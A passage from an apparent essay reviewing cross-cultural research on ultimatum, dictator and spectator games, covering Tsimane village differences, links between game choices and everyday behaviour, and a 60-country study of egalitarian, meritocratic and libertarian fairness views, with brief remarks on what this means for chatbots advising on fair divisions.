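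The researchers drew most of these parallels after seeing the results, and anyone who knows a society well can probably find some custom that resembles whatever its members did. For example, in a commentary on the article, Randolph Grace and Simon Kemp used results from larger countries and found that people rejected more ultimatum offers where governments spent more on health and pensions. They suggested that such people are used to better treatment or have welfare to fall back on, but admitted that they could have thought of an explanation for the opposite result.

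The Aché players may also have followed their rules for sharing meat because the researcher, Kim Hill, had just reminded them of those rules. To make sure they understood the game, he compared it to the way the Aché divide the fat of animals they hunt. In Lamalera, the researcher used packs of cigarettes instead of money to avoid any appearance of gambling, and people may share cigarettes more freely than cash.

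The Orma provide better evidence, because their custom implies a pattern of giving that the researchers could check. When an Orma community wants a road or a school, its households contribute to a collection called a *harambee*, and richer households are supposed to give more. Orma players recognized the common-fund game at once and named it "the harambee game". Richer players did contribute more. In the ultimatum game, which did not remind the Orma of a harambee, wealth made no difference to offers. This suggests that at least some players ask themselves what familiar situation a game resembles and then follow the rules for that situation. But only 24 people played the common-fund game, so the finding needs repeating.

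### Villages of one people

Norms might differ between neighbouring villages as well as between societies. In *Culture sometimes matters*, Gurven, Zanolini and Schniter (2008) ran a dictator game in nine Tsimane villages, where 211 people decided how to divide 20 bolivianos, a little less than a day's pay. Average gifts ranged from 28 percent in the village of Jerusalem to 51 percent in Chacal. This range is about as wide as the one across all 15 populations in the second project.

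Averages from 20 to 25 people vary by chance, so the true range between villages is probably narrower than the measured one. But chance alone would produce differences this large less than one time in a thousand. The same team ran every session with the same instructions, so a change of experimenter can't explain the differences either.

Markets don't explain the differences either. Gurven and colleagues found no link between dictator gifts and a village's population or distance from the market town. All nine villages lay within several hours' travel of the town, so this is a weak test of how markets affect whole societies. Still, the measures of outside contact that did matter were linked to smaller gifts, the opposite of what the market explanation predicts. Villages that dealt often with loggers gave about 7 points less, and people who spoke and read Spanish best gave about 17 points less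 than those who knew none.

The villagers had some idea of how their neighbours would behave. Gurven and colleagues offered a small reward for guessing the most common gift, and in six of the nine villages the guesses matched the village's own gifts better than they matched the gifts in most other villages. In eight villages, however, recipients expected less than people gave.

In a second round, the researchers told players that they would announce each person's name and gift at the end. If all Tsimane shared a rule about giving, announcing the gifts should have led more people to follow it and made the villages more alike. Average gifts rose only from 41 to 45 percent. The differences between villages shrank but did not disappear, and people within each village varied as much as before.

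Gurven and colleagues doubt that each village has a firm norm of its own. Families move often, and only 60 percent of the players had always lived in the village where they played. The researchers suspect that the gifts partly reflect a small group's current mood, including how much its members trust each other. This would help explain why dictator gifts averaged 41 percent across these nine villages, well above the Tsimane averages in both earlier projects.

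Any such average also predicts individual offers poorly. In the first project, a proposer's society accounted for about 12 percent of the variance in individual offers. The two indices accounted for roughly half of the differences between societies, so they can account for only about 6 percent of the variance in individual offers. In the second project, all the predictors together, including markets, religion, wealth and age, accounted for between 8 and 14 percent of the variance in individual offers.

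A person's village predicts how much they give about as well as their society does. Among the Tsimane, village accounted for 10 percent of the variation in gifts in the dictator game. Adding age, sex, schooling, Spanish ability, trips to town and several other personal characteristics raised the figure only to 13 percent. In all nine villages, some people gave about half and others gave between a quarter and a third, and the villages differed mainly in how many people did each.

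## Do choices in the games show what people think is fair?

Two people who disagree about what is fair could each give away 30 percent of the stake, and the data would not distinguish between them. One might believe that half would be fair but want the extra money. The other might believe that a windfall belongs to whoever receives it, and so consider 30 percent generous.

An offer of 26 percent shows that a player thinks 26 percent is fair only if several assumptions hold. The player must have understood the game as the researcher did and must have been thinking about fairness while dividing the money. The player must also have ignored any wish to keep more, any fear of refusal and any guess about what the researcher hoped to see. A claim about a whole people also requires that its members share the view the average suggests, which is doubtful for the Machiguenga because their offers varied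 so much. Researchers call this a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures what they take it to measure.

### How much of an offer is strategy

Fear of refusal is the easiest influence to check, because researchers can use the responders' answers to calculate the income-maximizing offer, the one that would have earned a proposer the most on average. In *The Tsimane' Rarely Punish*, Gurven calculates this offer for Cosincho, a Tsimane village of 215 people where he ran dictator and ultimatum games in 2002 for the second field project.

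Of the 33 responders in Cosincho, 12 said they would accept an offer of nothing, all but one would accept 10 percent, and all would accept 20 percent. A proposer would therefore earn an average of about 36 percent of the stake by offering nothing (0.36 × 100), about 87 percent by offering 10 percent (0.97 × 90), and 80 percent by offering 20 percent. The most profitable offer was 10 percent, but only 11 percent of proposers made it, and the average offer was 26 percent.

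The proposers did not know these odds, so some may have offered more to avoid a refusal. But the same people had played the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse, and on average they gave only 1.9 points less in that game. Twelve of the 36 gave more as dictators than they offered as proposers. Fear of refusal seems to explain very little of what people in Cosincho offered. However, everyone played the dictator game first, and the order may have hidden part of the difference.

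Caution influences offers more in other places, as some of the Los Angeles students' explanations showed. People may offer 40 percent in an ultimatum game mostly out of caution in one place and mostly for other reasons in another, so ultimatum offers are a poor way to compare views of fairness.

Dictator gifts avoid this problem, but they still mix a view of fairness with the wish to keep money. Players may also feel that keeping everything is the wrong answer, because a researcher has handed them cash and asked how much of it they will pass on. The economist John List (2007) tested this by letting some American dictators take a dollar from the other player as well as give. About a third of them gave anything, compared with about seven in ten in the ordinary game. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) used a double-blind procedure, in which even the experimenter could not tell who had given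 what, and nearly two thirds of their students gave nothing. In Cosincho, by contrast, Gurven was in the room with each player.

Henrich and colleagues partly answer the worry that people make offers to please the researcher. The Los Angeles students knew Henrich personally and expected to see him again, and they still offered far more than the Machiguenga did. In the first project, offers weren't consistently related to how long the researcher had already spent in the field. Wanting to please a familiar researcher should also raise offers, but most of the unusual field results were low. These checks make it unlikely that personal ties produced the main differences between societies, but they don't show how much less people would give with nobody watching. Carolyn Lesorogol and Jean Ensminger later ran double-blind dictator games in Africa and the United States and reported that the experimenter's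 influence differed between the two places. If so, subtracting the same amount everywhere wouldn't correct for it.

### What a refusal or an acceptance means

The minimum acceptable offer is no better a guide to where unfairness begins, because people refuse low offers for different reasons. In two large experiments, Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues compared how the same people behaved as responders and as dictators (*Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, 2014). Some of those who rejected low offers divided money fairly as dictators. Others did not, and appeared to reject offers out of spite. A high minimum can therefore come from someone who cares about equal shares or from someone who dislikes another person getting more than they do.

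Accepting an offer is just as ambiguous. The Tsimane do punish people who break their rules. Gurven describes a man who refused to hunt or share with a partner who had repeatedly left him out when dividing meat, and another whose wife's relatives beat him for infidelity. So tolerance of wrongdoing probably doesn't explain why Tsimane responders accepted almost any offer. Gurven suggests that they may have found a small offer unpleasant without thinking the proposer had done anything unfair.

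His interviews support this reading. When he asked about the rules for distributing various goods, people commonly answered that "you can give what you want". Four of the ten people he interviewed after the dictator game, and three of nine after the ultimatum game, said the game reminded them of nothing in their lives. Others thought of presents of fish or meat, of loggers who had promised to pay for timber and hadn't, or of river merchants who offer little because they can. One thought of people playing craps in the market town. A person who thinks of a present might well apply different rules from one who thinks of a merchant, even if they give the same amount.

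Someone who gives an unknown neighbour 26 percent of a windfall may think a quarter is the fair share, or may think any amount is acceptable. If no rule applies to such gifts, 26 percent shows how much the person felt like giving, and 10 or 50 percent would have been no less fair.

### Game choices and everyday behaviour

If the games measure a lasting concern for other people, generous players should also be more helpful outside the games. Gurven and Winking (2008), in *Collective Action in Action*, tested this in two Tsimane villages. In Cosincho, 71 people had played the dictator game (38 as givers) and 67 had played the ultimatum game (36 as proposers). In the larger village of Fátima, 73 people had played the third-party punishment game. Gurven and Winking already had records of daily life in Cosincho from other research, so they did not need to rely on what people said about their own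 generosity.

One of the everyday measures was work on a village well. The research team bought concrete to finish an abandoned well, and the chief went from house to house asking men to help. The job took about nine working days, and 19 of the 41 eligible men worked at least once. The anthropologists could compare work and offers for 18 men, and found no clear link between the two. The correlation with days worked was -0.21 for dictator gifts and 0.14 for ultimatum offers. Men who lived far away had less to gain from the well, but adjusting for distance did not change the result.

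To measure food sharing, observers recorded who had obtained the food people were eating. The 14 producers with enough data gave an average of 63 percent of their food to people outside their immediate family. Those who shared more made higher ultimatum offers but did not give clearly more in the dictator game. Observers also noted at regular intervals who was visiting another household, who was spending time with people outside the family, and who was serving or drinking home-brewed manioc beer. Offers were unrelated to time spent visiting, the number of people someone usually spent time with, or the amount of beer served. People who often drank other households' beer gave somewhat less in the dictator game.

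In Fátima, a visiting priest announced a village feast a week after the game and urged everyone to bring food. People from only 10 of the 85 households brought food or helped, while adults from 34 households ate. Whether players helped was unrelated to how much they gave in the third-party game (0.09) or how readily they punished (0.02).

Gurven and Winking made 20 comparisons and found two links, one between food sharing and ultimatum offers and one between drinking and dictator gifts. Neither was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. At their lenient threshold, about one comparison in ten would pass by chance, so chance alone would produce about two links in 20 comparisons.

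The samples were small, with as few as nine people in some comparisons. The anthropologists calculated that about 13 of the 20 comparisons should have passed if every true correlation were 0.4, and about five if every one were 0.2. The results are therefore evidence against a moderate link between the games and daily life, but the comparisons could easily have missed a weak one.

The everyday measures may also be flawed. Visiting and drinking beer are sociable but aren't sacrifices, and a man who digs a well near his house gets water from it. Of the 15 possible pairs of everyday measures, only work on the well and serving beer were reliably correlated. If people who help with one thing are no more likely to help with another, there may be no general generosity for a game to measure. Gurven and Winking conclude that people respond mainly to the situation they are in, including what they give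 up by helping and who will notice.

The money in the games is also a windfall, while food takes work to produce. When Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002) made American students earn the money by answering quiz questions, the students gave very little of it away.

A person's choice in one game may not even predict their choice in the same game later. Twelve people in Cosincho were givers in a dictator game in both 2000 and 2002, and Gurven found no reliable correlation between their two gifts. Eight gave less the second time, three gave more and one gave the same. Twelve people are too few to settle the matter, but gifts that change this much cannot be expected to predict who will dig a well.

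### Generous neighbours who keep the money

Gurven and Winking report that Kim Hill and Gurven similarly found no relation between how much food Aché individuals shared and how much they offered in the ultimatum game or contributed to a common fund. This held even in a public version, where others could learn what each player had done. Gurven and Winking knew of only one other direct comparison, in which Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier found a weak positive link between giving in a donation experiment and ordinary charitable giving. Those two situations are far more alike than playing an ultimatum game and dividing meat.

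In 2004 Polly Wiessner, an anthropologist who has long studied the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, ran the dictator and ultimatum games in three villages in Namibia, with $10 to divide each time, and then tracked what happened to the money. The website Peaceful Societies summarizes her 2009 article on the study. The players insisted on a minimum gift of $1, since otherwise it would not be a game of giving. They gave little in the dictator game and even less in the ultimatum game that followed, although the threat of refusal should have pushed offers up. Wiessner suspected they had become convinced that nobody would find out what they gave. In one village, players told her that since no one knew what anyone else was giving, everybody should be happy with a dollar or two.

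Over the next few days, some of the players went to town to shop with their own and other people's winnings. Those who returned from the town of Gam pooled the food they had bought and shared the cooked meals equally, although they had not contributed equally. They left out a group of villagers who had recently failed to share a goat's meat properly, and loudly criticized them during the meal. The two sides fought the next day, and the excluded group moved away.

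According to Wiessner's abstract, which Cognition and Culture's *Do economic games tell us something about real behaviours?* reproduces, the players were stingy and did not punish in the experiments, but they were generous and did punish in everyday life. The argument over the goat shows that the Ju/'hoansi have demanding rules about food and make considerable sacrifices to enforce them, whereas the games alone would suggest that they accept very unequal shares. The players were also hungry and short of cash because their welfare payments had not arrived, which is another reason not to read a small gift as a considered judgment about fair division.

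### Cigarettes, invented offers and other differences in procedure

Differences in how researchers ran the games could also make choices differ between societies, even where people agree about what is fair. This is mainly a problem for the first project. Henrich and colleagues list many smaller variations besides the cigarettes that replaced cash in Lamalera and the comparison with meat sharing that Hill gave the Aché. At eight field sites, researchers told players that the money was for the pair, while at three they said it was for the proposer. This could matter a great deal, since people may feel entitled to keep money that the researcher has called theirs.

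Researchers in Mongolia and Lamalera gave responders invented low offers to see whether they would refuse them, and Hill used a few among the Aché. People waiting to play could talk to each other in some places, but researchers forbade it in others. In Ecuador, Patton gathered his players by calling a *minga*, the usual way people there assemble for communal work. That invitation could have put them in a cooperative frame of mind before they heard the rules.

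Henrich and colleagues reply that no procedure was consistently associated with high or low offers. Among the Machiguenga, Henrich found no difference between explaining the game to groups and to individuals, or between gathering the players in one place and visiting them at home. In experiments with students, changes such as describing the proposer as a seller who sets a price move the average offer by about 10 percent of the stake, compared with a gap of 22 percentage points between the Machiguenga and the Los Angeles students. But students have much in common with each other, and people who have never met an abstract bargaining task may rely more on hints about what it resembles, so the small effects among students offer only modest reassurance about the field results.

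Comparisons within one researcher's work are more convincing. The Achuar and Quichua heard the same invitation to a *minga* and the same instructions from Patton, yet their average offers differed by 18 points. In Chile, Henrich ran identical common-fund games with Mapuche farmers and their non-Mapuche neighbours, whom the Mapuche call Huinca. The two groups have lived side by side and intermarried for at least a century. The Mapuche contributed an average of about a third of their money and the Huinca 58 percent, though each group had only 12 players. The second project used one protocol at every site and still found large differences.

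Researchers' procedures probably did not create most of the variation between societies. A standard protocol makes it more likely that these differences are real, but it doesn't establish that they concern fairness, because people can hear identical instructions and still think they are playing different games.

### Rules for strangers

Critics have made broader versions of these objections. Steven Levitt and John List (2007) argue that experiments on generosity differ from ordinary life in ways that systematically affect choices. Players know they are being studied, the researcher sets their options, and volunteers may not be typical. Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) compared choices in several games with the same participants' behaviour outside them. They found that the games explained little of that behaviour, and their review of earlier research also found a weak link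 on average. The Tsimane result is therefore not unique to the Tsimane or to how Gurven and Winking measured helpfulness.

Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein (2006) question whether players respond to the game the researcher describes or, as in the misplaced-instinct account, react as if their reputation were at stake. Gurven raised a similar doubt in *Economic Games Among the Amazonian Tsimane*, since people with little experience of anonymous dealings may not treat a game as anonymous and one-off. But he later observed that many Tsimane players did not mind being paid in front of others, which suggests that they weren't very worried about being found out. The Ju/'hoansi in Wiessner's games seem to have fully understood that they were anonymous and taken advantage of it.

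In *Preferences and constraints*, Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020) argue that critics often wrongly expect the games to predict behaviour in other settings. Behaviour in a market does not predict behaviour in a place of worship, but nobody concludes that either is unreal. An anonymous game may reveal what people prefer when they owe the recipient nothing and fear no gossip, and it may also reflect local norms for dealing with strangers. This fits Henrich and his co-authors' explanation of the link between offers and market integration. It also resolves the apparent contradiction in the Ju/'hoan results, since a community can have strict rules about meat but none about a stranger's share of a researcher's money.

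Pisor and colleagues also show that people play differently when they know who the other player is. Gervais showed people on the Fijian island of Yasawa photographs of members of their own community and let them give coins to each person, take coins away or pay to reduce what that person received. Players explained that they wanted to help the "weak" and punish "moneyheads". They were more generous and more punitive than players in anonymous games, and two to three times as likely to connect the task with daily life as people in neighbouring communities who had played the anonymous versions. In Henrich and Henrich's experiments on the same island, most people would have accepted an offer of zero. Yasawans apparently have strong views about who deserves what, but can't apply them in an anonymous game because they don't know who the other player is.

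Need had a similar effect in a game that Pisor and Gurven ran in Bolivia. Tsimane players saw photographs of strangers from their own and other ethnic groups, and were 60 percent less likely to give a coin to someone from a group they thought had good access to markets. They often said they preferred to give to people in greater need. In an anonymous dictator game, they would have lacked the information about recipients that they considered relevant to a fair division.

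Defenders of the games can also point out that a community's average choice may reveal something about the community even if its members' separate choices predict nothing about them. One person's gift depends on that day's mood, need for cash and understanding of the task. Across several dozen players, many of these influences cancel out, while a habit that most players share does not. Gurven and Winking accept that averages may be informative in this way, and mention the Orma *harambee* and the refusal of large gifts in New Guinea as cases where game results seem to match local values.

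Averaging doesn't help when the same passing influence affects an entire village. In 1999 the people of Cachuela, a small Tsimane village, made the lowest contributions in a common-fund game, even though they visited each other, worked together and shared more than people in other villages did. Two years later the village broke apart after a series of conflicts ended in violence. Gurven and Winking suggest that the low contributions may have reflected a lack of trust that the anthropologists had not recognized, but they tell the story as a warning against explaining game results after the fact. If they are right about the distrust, the contributions reflected a real feature of life in Cachuela rather than the villagers' views about fair shares.

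### Asking people what is right

A more direct approach is to ask people which choices are right, but they may give whatever answer makes them look good, since they lose nothing by doing so. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) therefore paid people for accurate answers about norms. They described each choice open to a dictator and asked people to rate how socially appropriate it was, from very inappropriate to very appropriate. Raters earned money for giving the same rating as most others in the session. This gave them a reason to report the view they thought was common, even if they disagreed with it.

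They applied the method to two versions of the dictator game with the same possible outcomes. In the ordinary version, the dictator starts with $10 and the other player with nothing. In the second version, both start with $5, and the dictator can either give or take. A dictator who wants to end with all $10 gives nothing in the ordinary version but has to take the other player's $5 in the second. Raters considered the taking worse, and dictators in a separate experiment shared more when being selfish meant taking. Since the money at stake was the same, the difference in behaviour seems to have come from what people thought was appropriate. The result also supports using norms to explain gifts without assuming that people give exactly what they think is fair.

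Paying people to match others' answers has its own drawback, because people who try to coordinate tend to pick whatever stands out. In Cosincho, Gurven offered 59 people a reward for naming the forest animal that most other villagers would name. Nearly a third said tapir, the most popular answer, although tapirs are rare and most of the animals that people there encounter are small monkeys, birds and coatis. An even split stands out in the same way when the question is about dividing money, so some people might call it the right answer merely because they expect others to. Krupka and Weber reduce this risk by asking people to rate every choice instead of picking the best one, but they can't eliminate it.

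A researcher also has to decide whose view to ask for. "What do you think is right?", "What do most people here think is right?" and "What do most people here do?" can have different answers. When researchers ran dictator games in nine Tsimane villages, they also asked about the proper amount to give. Gurven and Winking report that people's guesses about the most common gift roughly matched what villagers called proper or fair. This is some of the best evidence that gifts and views of fairness are related, at least at the village level. But villages still differed after the researchers allowed for these stated expectations, so views about the proper amount were only part of the explanation.

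House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) also found this relation in a comparison of eight societies, *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. Adults' judgments about the correct choice in a sharing task predicted how other adults in the same society behaved. This is stronger evidence than a match between a person's own judgment and choice, since people often adjust their principles to justify what they have just done.

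House and colleagues also presented children with unfamiliar norms and observed whether their choices changed. Children's responsiveness to these norms developed similarly in all eight societies, emerging in middle childhood, when their sharing also began to differ between societies. The psychologists conclude that children everywhere become similarly ready to follow norms, and that different local norms then lead them to behave differently. A companion article, *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), found that 603 children in six societies also began to punish selfishness on others' behalf in middle childhood, and that this developed similarly in each society.

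These results tie the field data to fairness more firmly than the offers alone could, because they show that people give more where their neighbours think they should. But a society's average gift can still differ from its norm. Suppose people in one society think giving 50 percent is right but give 40 percent on average, while people in another think 40 percent is right but give 30. The norm would perfectly predict the difference in giving between the two societies, but the average gift in each would be 10 points below what people there think is right.

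## What do people choose when dividing money between others?

In a spectator experiment, a person decides how much each of two strangers will earn. The spectator gets none of the money, and neither stranger can reject the division. This removes the wish to keep money and the fear of refusal, two motives that make choices in the games harder to interpret.

A chatbot asked how two colleagues should split a bonus is in a position similar to a spectator's. It has no claim on the bonus, and neither colleague can punish it for suggesting a low share. A model's own judgment is therefore better compared with a spectator's choice than with an ultimatum offer.

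Researchers can also tell spectators why one person has earned more than the other. Most real disputes about pay concern such reasons, which the games leave out. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, argue that every common view of fairness implies an equal split when nobody has earned the money, though they overlook people who think a windfall belongs to whoever receives it.

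### Three views of a fair division

Suppose one worker makes 20 baskets and sells them for $1 each. Another makes 10 baskets and, by pure luck, finds a buyer who pays $4 for each one. The first earns $20 and the second $40.

An egalitarian would give each worker $30, because neither performance nor luck justifies a difference. A meritocrat would divide the $60 in proportion to the baskets, giving $40 to the first worker and $20 to the second. A libertarian would leave the earnings at $20 and $40, provided nobody cheated. ("Libertarian" has only this narrow meaning here, and someone who holds the view needn't oppose taxes or government.)

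Almås and colleagues recount an experiment, published in 2000, in which the economist James Konow asked undergraduates in Los Angeles to act as impartial spectators and divide earnings between two people who had done a task. The students mostly divided the money in proportion to performance.

### The United States and Norway

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) extended the method to the general population, comparing the United States and Norway. They hired workers through an online labour market, paired them, and assigned $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. A spectator could then move any amount from the first worker to the second.

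The economists randomly varied why one worker had received the $6. In the luck condition, a lottery had picked the winner. In the merit condition, the money had gone to the more productive worker. A third condition also used a lottery, but taking $2 from the winner gave the other worker only $1.

The economists measured how much inequality a spectator accepted by dividing the gap between the two workers' final payments by the sum of those payments. Leaving the earnings at $6 and $0 scores 1, dividing them into $4.50 and $1.50 scores 0.5, and splitting them equally scores 0. The economists call this score a Gini coefficient, after the usual measure of income inequality, but a score for two workers is not comparable with a country's Gini coefficient.

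Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in all three conditions. In both countries, people accepted much more inequality when the winner had performed better than in the luck condition, with the average score rising by about 0.20 in the United States and about 0.15 in Norway. The cost of redistribution made little difference in either country.

The United States and Norway had similar shares of meritocrats. Norway had many more egalitarians, and the United States had many more libertarians, who accepted inequality even when it came from a lottery. Almås and colleagues think people debating American "meritocracy" often miss this, because a system that leaves a lot to luck is closer to the libertarian view.

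### Sixty countries

In *Fairness Across the World*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in September 2026, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. These countries contain about 80 percent of the world's population. Gallup recruited nationally representative samples of spectators in 2018 as part of its World Poll, with at least 1,000 people in each country, over 3,600 in China and 3,000 in India.

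Each spectator saw one condition and made one choice, which determined the pay of a real pair of workers. According to the AEA RCT Registry's entry for *Fairness Across the World* (2019), the researchers told spectators that their decision would have consequences, unlike an answer to an ordinary survey question. The workers came from the same online pool everywhere, and the researchers adjusted the stated sums for local prices. Spectators had three options: leave the earnings at $6 and $0, change them to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. When redistribution was costly, the last two options became $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 each.

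In an early presentation, also called *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) reported that the average inequality score across all the countries was 0.259 higher in the merit condition than in the luck condition. The score would rise by that much if about 26 in every 100 spectators switched from splitting the money equally to leaving the winner with everything. Making redistribution costly raised the score by 0.050, about a fifth as much.

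Economists have traditionally expected cost to matter more, and the team uses a simple model to interpret the result. A spectator chooses an amount *y* for the worker who has earned nothing, and considers *m* the fair amount. The spectator picks the *y* that makes this expression as large as possible:

−β(*y* − *m*)² − (*cy*)²

The first part penalizes departures from the fair amount, and β is the weight the spectator puts on fairness. The second part penalizes waste, where *c* is the money lost for each dollar that arrives. If redistribution is free, *c* is 0 and the spectator gives *m*. If a dollar is lost for each dollar that arrives, *c* is 1 and the best choice is *m* × β/(β + 1). A spectator with a β of 4 would give four fifths of the fair amount, and one with a β of 19 would give 95 percent. People respond little to cost, which suggests that most put a high weight on fairness.

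Spectators had only three options, though, so they couldn't reduce the transfer slightly, and this may hide some concern about waste. It can't be the whole explanation, because Americans and Norwegians could choose any amount in the earlier experiment and still barely responded to the cost. Some groups do care about it. For *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 271 business students at Cornell University. Introducing the same cost raised the students' average score by about 0.2.

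Preuss and colleagues also pooled four representative American samples and found an average score of 0.29 when luck decided the outcome and 0.57 when performance did. With $6 to divide, a score of 0.29 corresponds to payments of about $3.87 and $2.13, and 0.57 to about $4.71 and $1.29. The business students accepted more inequality in both cases, with averages of 0.43 and 0.61.

### From choices to fairness views

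A spectator who sees only the luck condition and splits the money equally might be an egalitarian or a meritocrat, since both reject inequality that comes from a lottery. The researchers therefore compare people who saw different conditions to estimate what share of a population holds each view.

The invented numbers below show how this works. Each column describes 100 people.

| Choice | Told the winner was lucky | Told the winner performed better |
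|---|---|---|
| Equal split ($3 and $3) | 45 | 20 |
| Partial redistribution ($4.50 and $1.50) | 20 | 25 |
| No change ($6 and $0) | 35 | 55 |

The share of egalitarians is the easiest to estimate. Twenty people split the money equally even though one worker had performed better, so the estimate is 20 percent.

The other 80 people in the merit column accepted some inequality, but many of them might have accepted it after a lottery too. Because people were assigned to conditions at random, the luck column can be used to estimate how many. In that column, 55 of the 100 people accepted some inequality. The difference, 25 percent, is the estimated share of meritocrats, people who accept inequality because of performance and would not accept it otherwise. This estimate assumes that nobody accepts inequality that comes from luck but rejects it when it comes from performance.

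The 20 people who redistributed part of a lottery winner's money are harder to classify. If a libertarian is anyone who accepts some inequality from luck, 55 percent of people are libertarians and everyone fits one of the three views. But a consistent libertarian would leave the lottery result alone. By that stricter definition, only 35 percent are libertarians, and another 20 percent fit none of the three views.

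This leftover group can be large. Preuss and colleagues classified 9.9 percent of their business students as egalitarians, 22.6 percent as meritocrats and 23.2 percent as libertarians. The other 44.3 percent fit none of the three categories. Each student chose in all three conditions, so the researchers could look at individual patterns. Many of the unclassified students took more from lucky winners than from better workers, but still let the lucky winners end up ahead. The leftover share is much smaller in representative American samples. However, Hufe and Weishaar (2025), in *Just Cheap Talk?*, found that most of their respondents held positions between the strict views, so such positions are not limited to business students.

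### Where countries disagree

Almås and colleagues found that countries disagree mainly about luck. Science Norway, which interviewed one of the economists for *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, reports that Norwegians most often shared a lottery winner's money, while Chinese spectators intervened much less. *Luck or merit?*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the journal article, reports that majorities in China and India oppose redistributing gains from chance. A chatbot that always recommended splitting such gains equally would therefore match the usual choice in Norway but not the majority view in China or India.

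The next table shows where eight of the 60 countries rank, using the order in the early presentation by Almås and colleagues. In the first two columns of ranks, 1 is the country where people accepted the least inequality and 60 the country where they accepted the most. In the last column, 1 is the country where it mattered least whether the winner had been lucky or had performed better.

| Country | Inequality from luck | Inequality from performance | Difference between the two |
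|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 57 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 60 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 54 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 50 |
| Tanzania | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 1 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 2 |

The reason for the winner's success had little effect on spectators' choices in either China or Bangladesh, but the two groups chose quite differently. Chinese spectators tended to leave the winner well ahead. Bangladeshi spectators did more than those in any other country to even out earnings that reflected performance. A model that had learned only that non-Western populations are "less meritocratic" could not predict this difference.

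Small differences in rank mean little, because in most countries only about 330 people saw each condition. For example, the winner's performance mattered more to Americans than to Norwegians in the earlier comparison, but more to Norwegians in the 60-country ranking. Sampling or the smaller set of options may explain the reversal.

Richer countries tend to have more meritocrats. Almås and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between a country's share of meritocrats and its income per person (on a logarithmic scale), so income accounts for a little under 40 percent of the variation between countries. They can't tell whether meritocratic institutions teach people to reward performance or whether people who already want to reward it build such institutions. People in the mostly rich countries of the OECD also accepted less inequality from luck, and more from performance, than people elsewhere.

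This looks like a divide between WEIRD populations and everyone else, roughly as the economists describe it, but with many exceptions. Egypt and Jordan were among the five countries that accepted the least inequality from luck, while Spain ranked 46th and Germany 37th. Canadians and Americans differed considerably even though both are WEIRD.

### Fairness views and opinions about society

Two people with the same fairness view can disagree about whether their country is fair because they have different beliefs about why some people in it are rich. A meritocrat will accept the inequality if they think it comes from hard work, but not if they think it comes from inheritance. In a spectator experiment, researchers avoid this complication by telling participants what caused the inequality.

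Almås and colleagues asked about such beliefs separately and found that people around the world think luck does more than merit to create inequality in their countries. These beliefs were unrelated to people's choices in the experiment, but both the beliefs and the choices helped predict whether people wanted their government to reduce inequality. When a language model is asked about taxing the rich, its answer likewise mixes a view of fairness with assumptions about how people become rich.

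The link with political opinions also supports the method. Choices in the games had no clear connection with everyday helpfulness among the Tsimane, but spectators' choices seem to reflect the views they are meant to measure more closely. In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) studied the United States and five European countries and found large differences in support for taxes and transfers between people with egalitarian, meritocratic and libertarian views. However, people give up nothing by supporting a tax in a survey, so this is weaker evidence than a link with some real sacrifice would be.

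Hufe and Weishaar found that high stakes did not significantly change people's answers about fairness, and they conclude that questions about realistic but hypothetical cases are also useful. This makes some sense for spectators, who have no money of their own at stake either way.

### Other reasons to leave the money alone

A spectator who leaves all $6 with a lottery winner looks like a libertarian in the data. The spectator may think the result is fair, but might instead feel that strangers' pay is none of their business, or not care enough to change anything.

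How the options are presented can affect how many people leave the money where it is. When researchers made "no redistribution" a more prominent choice in another spectator experiment, the share of people who chose it rose from 12 to 38 percent, and the average inequality score rose from 0.42 to 0.56. The 60-country experiment used the same options everywhere, so wording alone shouldn't create differences between countries. But if people in some countries are more reluctant to overrule an arrangement somebody else made, that reluctance could explain part of the difference between China and Norway.

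The word "luck" may also mean different things to different people. Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists, told Science Norway that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck and everything happens for a reason. Someone who believes this may think a lottery winner has a good claim to the money. They would count as a libertarian who accepts inequality from luck, even though they don't think luck was involved.

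Spectators also learn who won and why, but not which worker is poorer, older or supporting a family. Need mattered to the Tsimane and Yasawan players who saw photographs of the recipients. The experiment tests whether people distinguish performance from luck, which researchers from a meritocratic country would naturally think to test, but other distinctions can also matter in a fair division.

### Merit in small-scale societies

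A small population can have little or no effect on a national average. Fewer than 20,000 of Bolivia's more than 11 million people are Tsimane, so a random sample of 1,000 Bolivians would include one or two of them. Bolivia's place in the 60-country ranking is therefore almost no evidence of how the Tsimane would divide money between two strangers, and the same is true of Tanzania and the Hadza.

In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere*, Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello (2015) compared how children in three cultures divided the rewards of a shared task when one child had contributed more than the other. German children divided the rewards in close proportion to each child's contribution. Samburu children in Kenya did not take contributions into account. Children among the Akhoe Hai//om of Namibia, who live partly by hunting and gathering, divided the rewards more equally than children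 in the other two groups, and contributions had only a small effect.

These children were dividing rewards they had helped earn, so unlike spectators, they could gain or lose from the division. But simple selfishness would not explain why German children rewarded merit so precisely and Samburu children ignored it. Schäfer and her colleagues conclude that rewarding merit is a norm some cultures teach, rather than an intuition all humans share. Samburu society gives authority to older people, so children there may learn to consider something other than individual output when deciding who should get more.

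Almås and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which most Norwegian fifth-graders were egalitarians, while from seventh grade onward the most common view was meritocratic. The change might be due to age alone or to several years in schools that reward performance. The comparison of three cultures suggests that learning is at least part of the explanation, since a purely biological timetable should not differ so much between Germany and Kenya.

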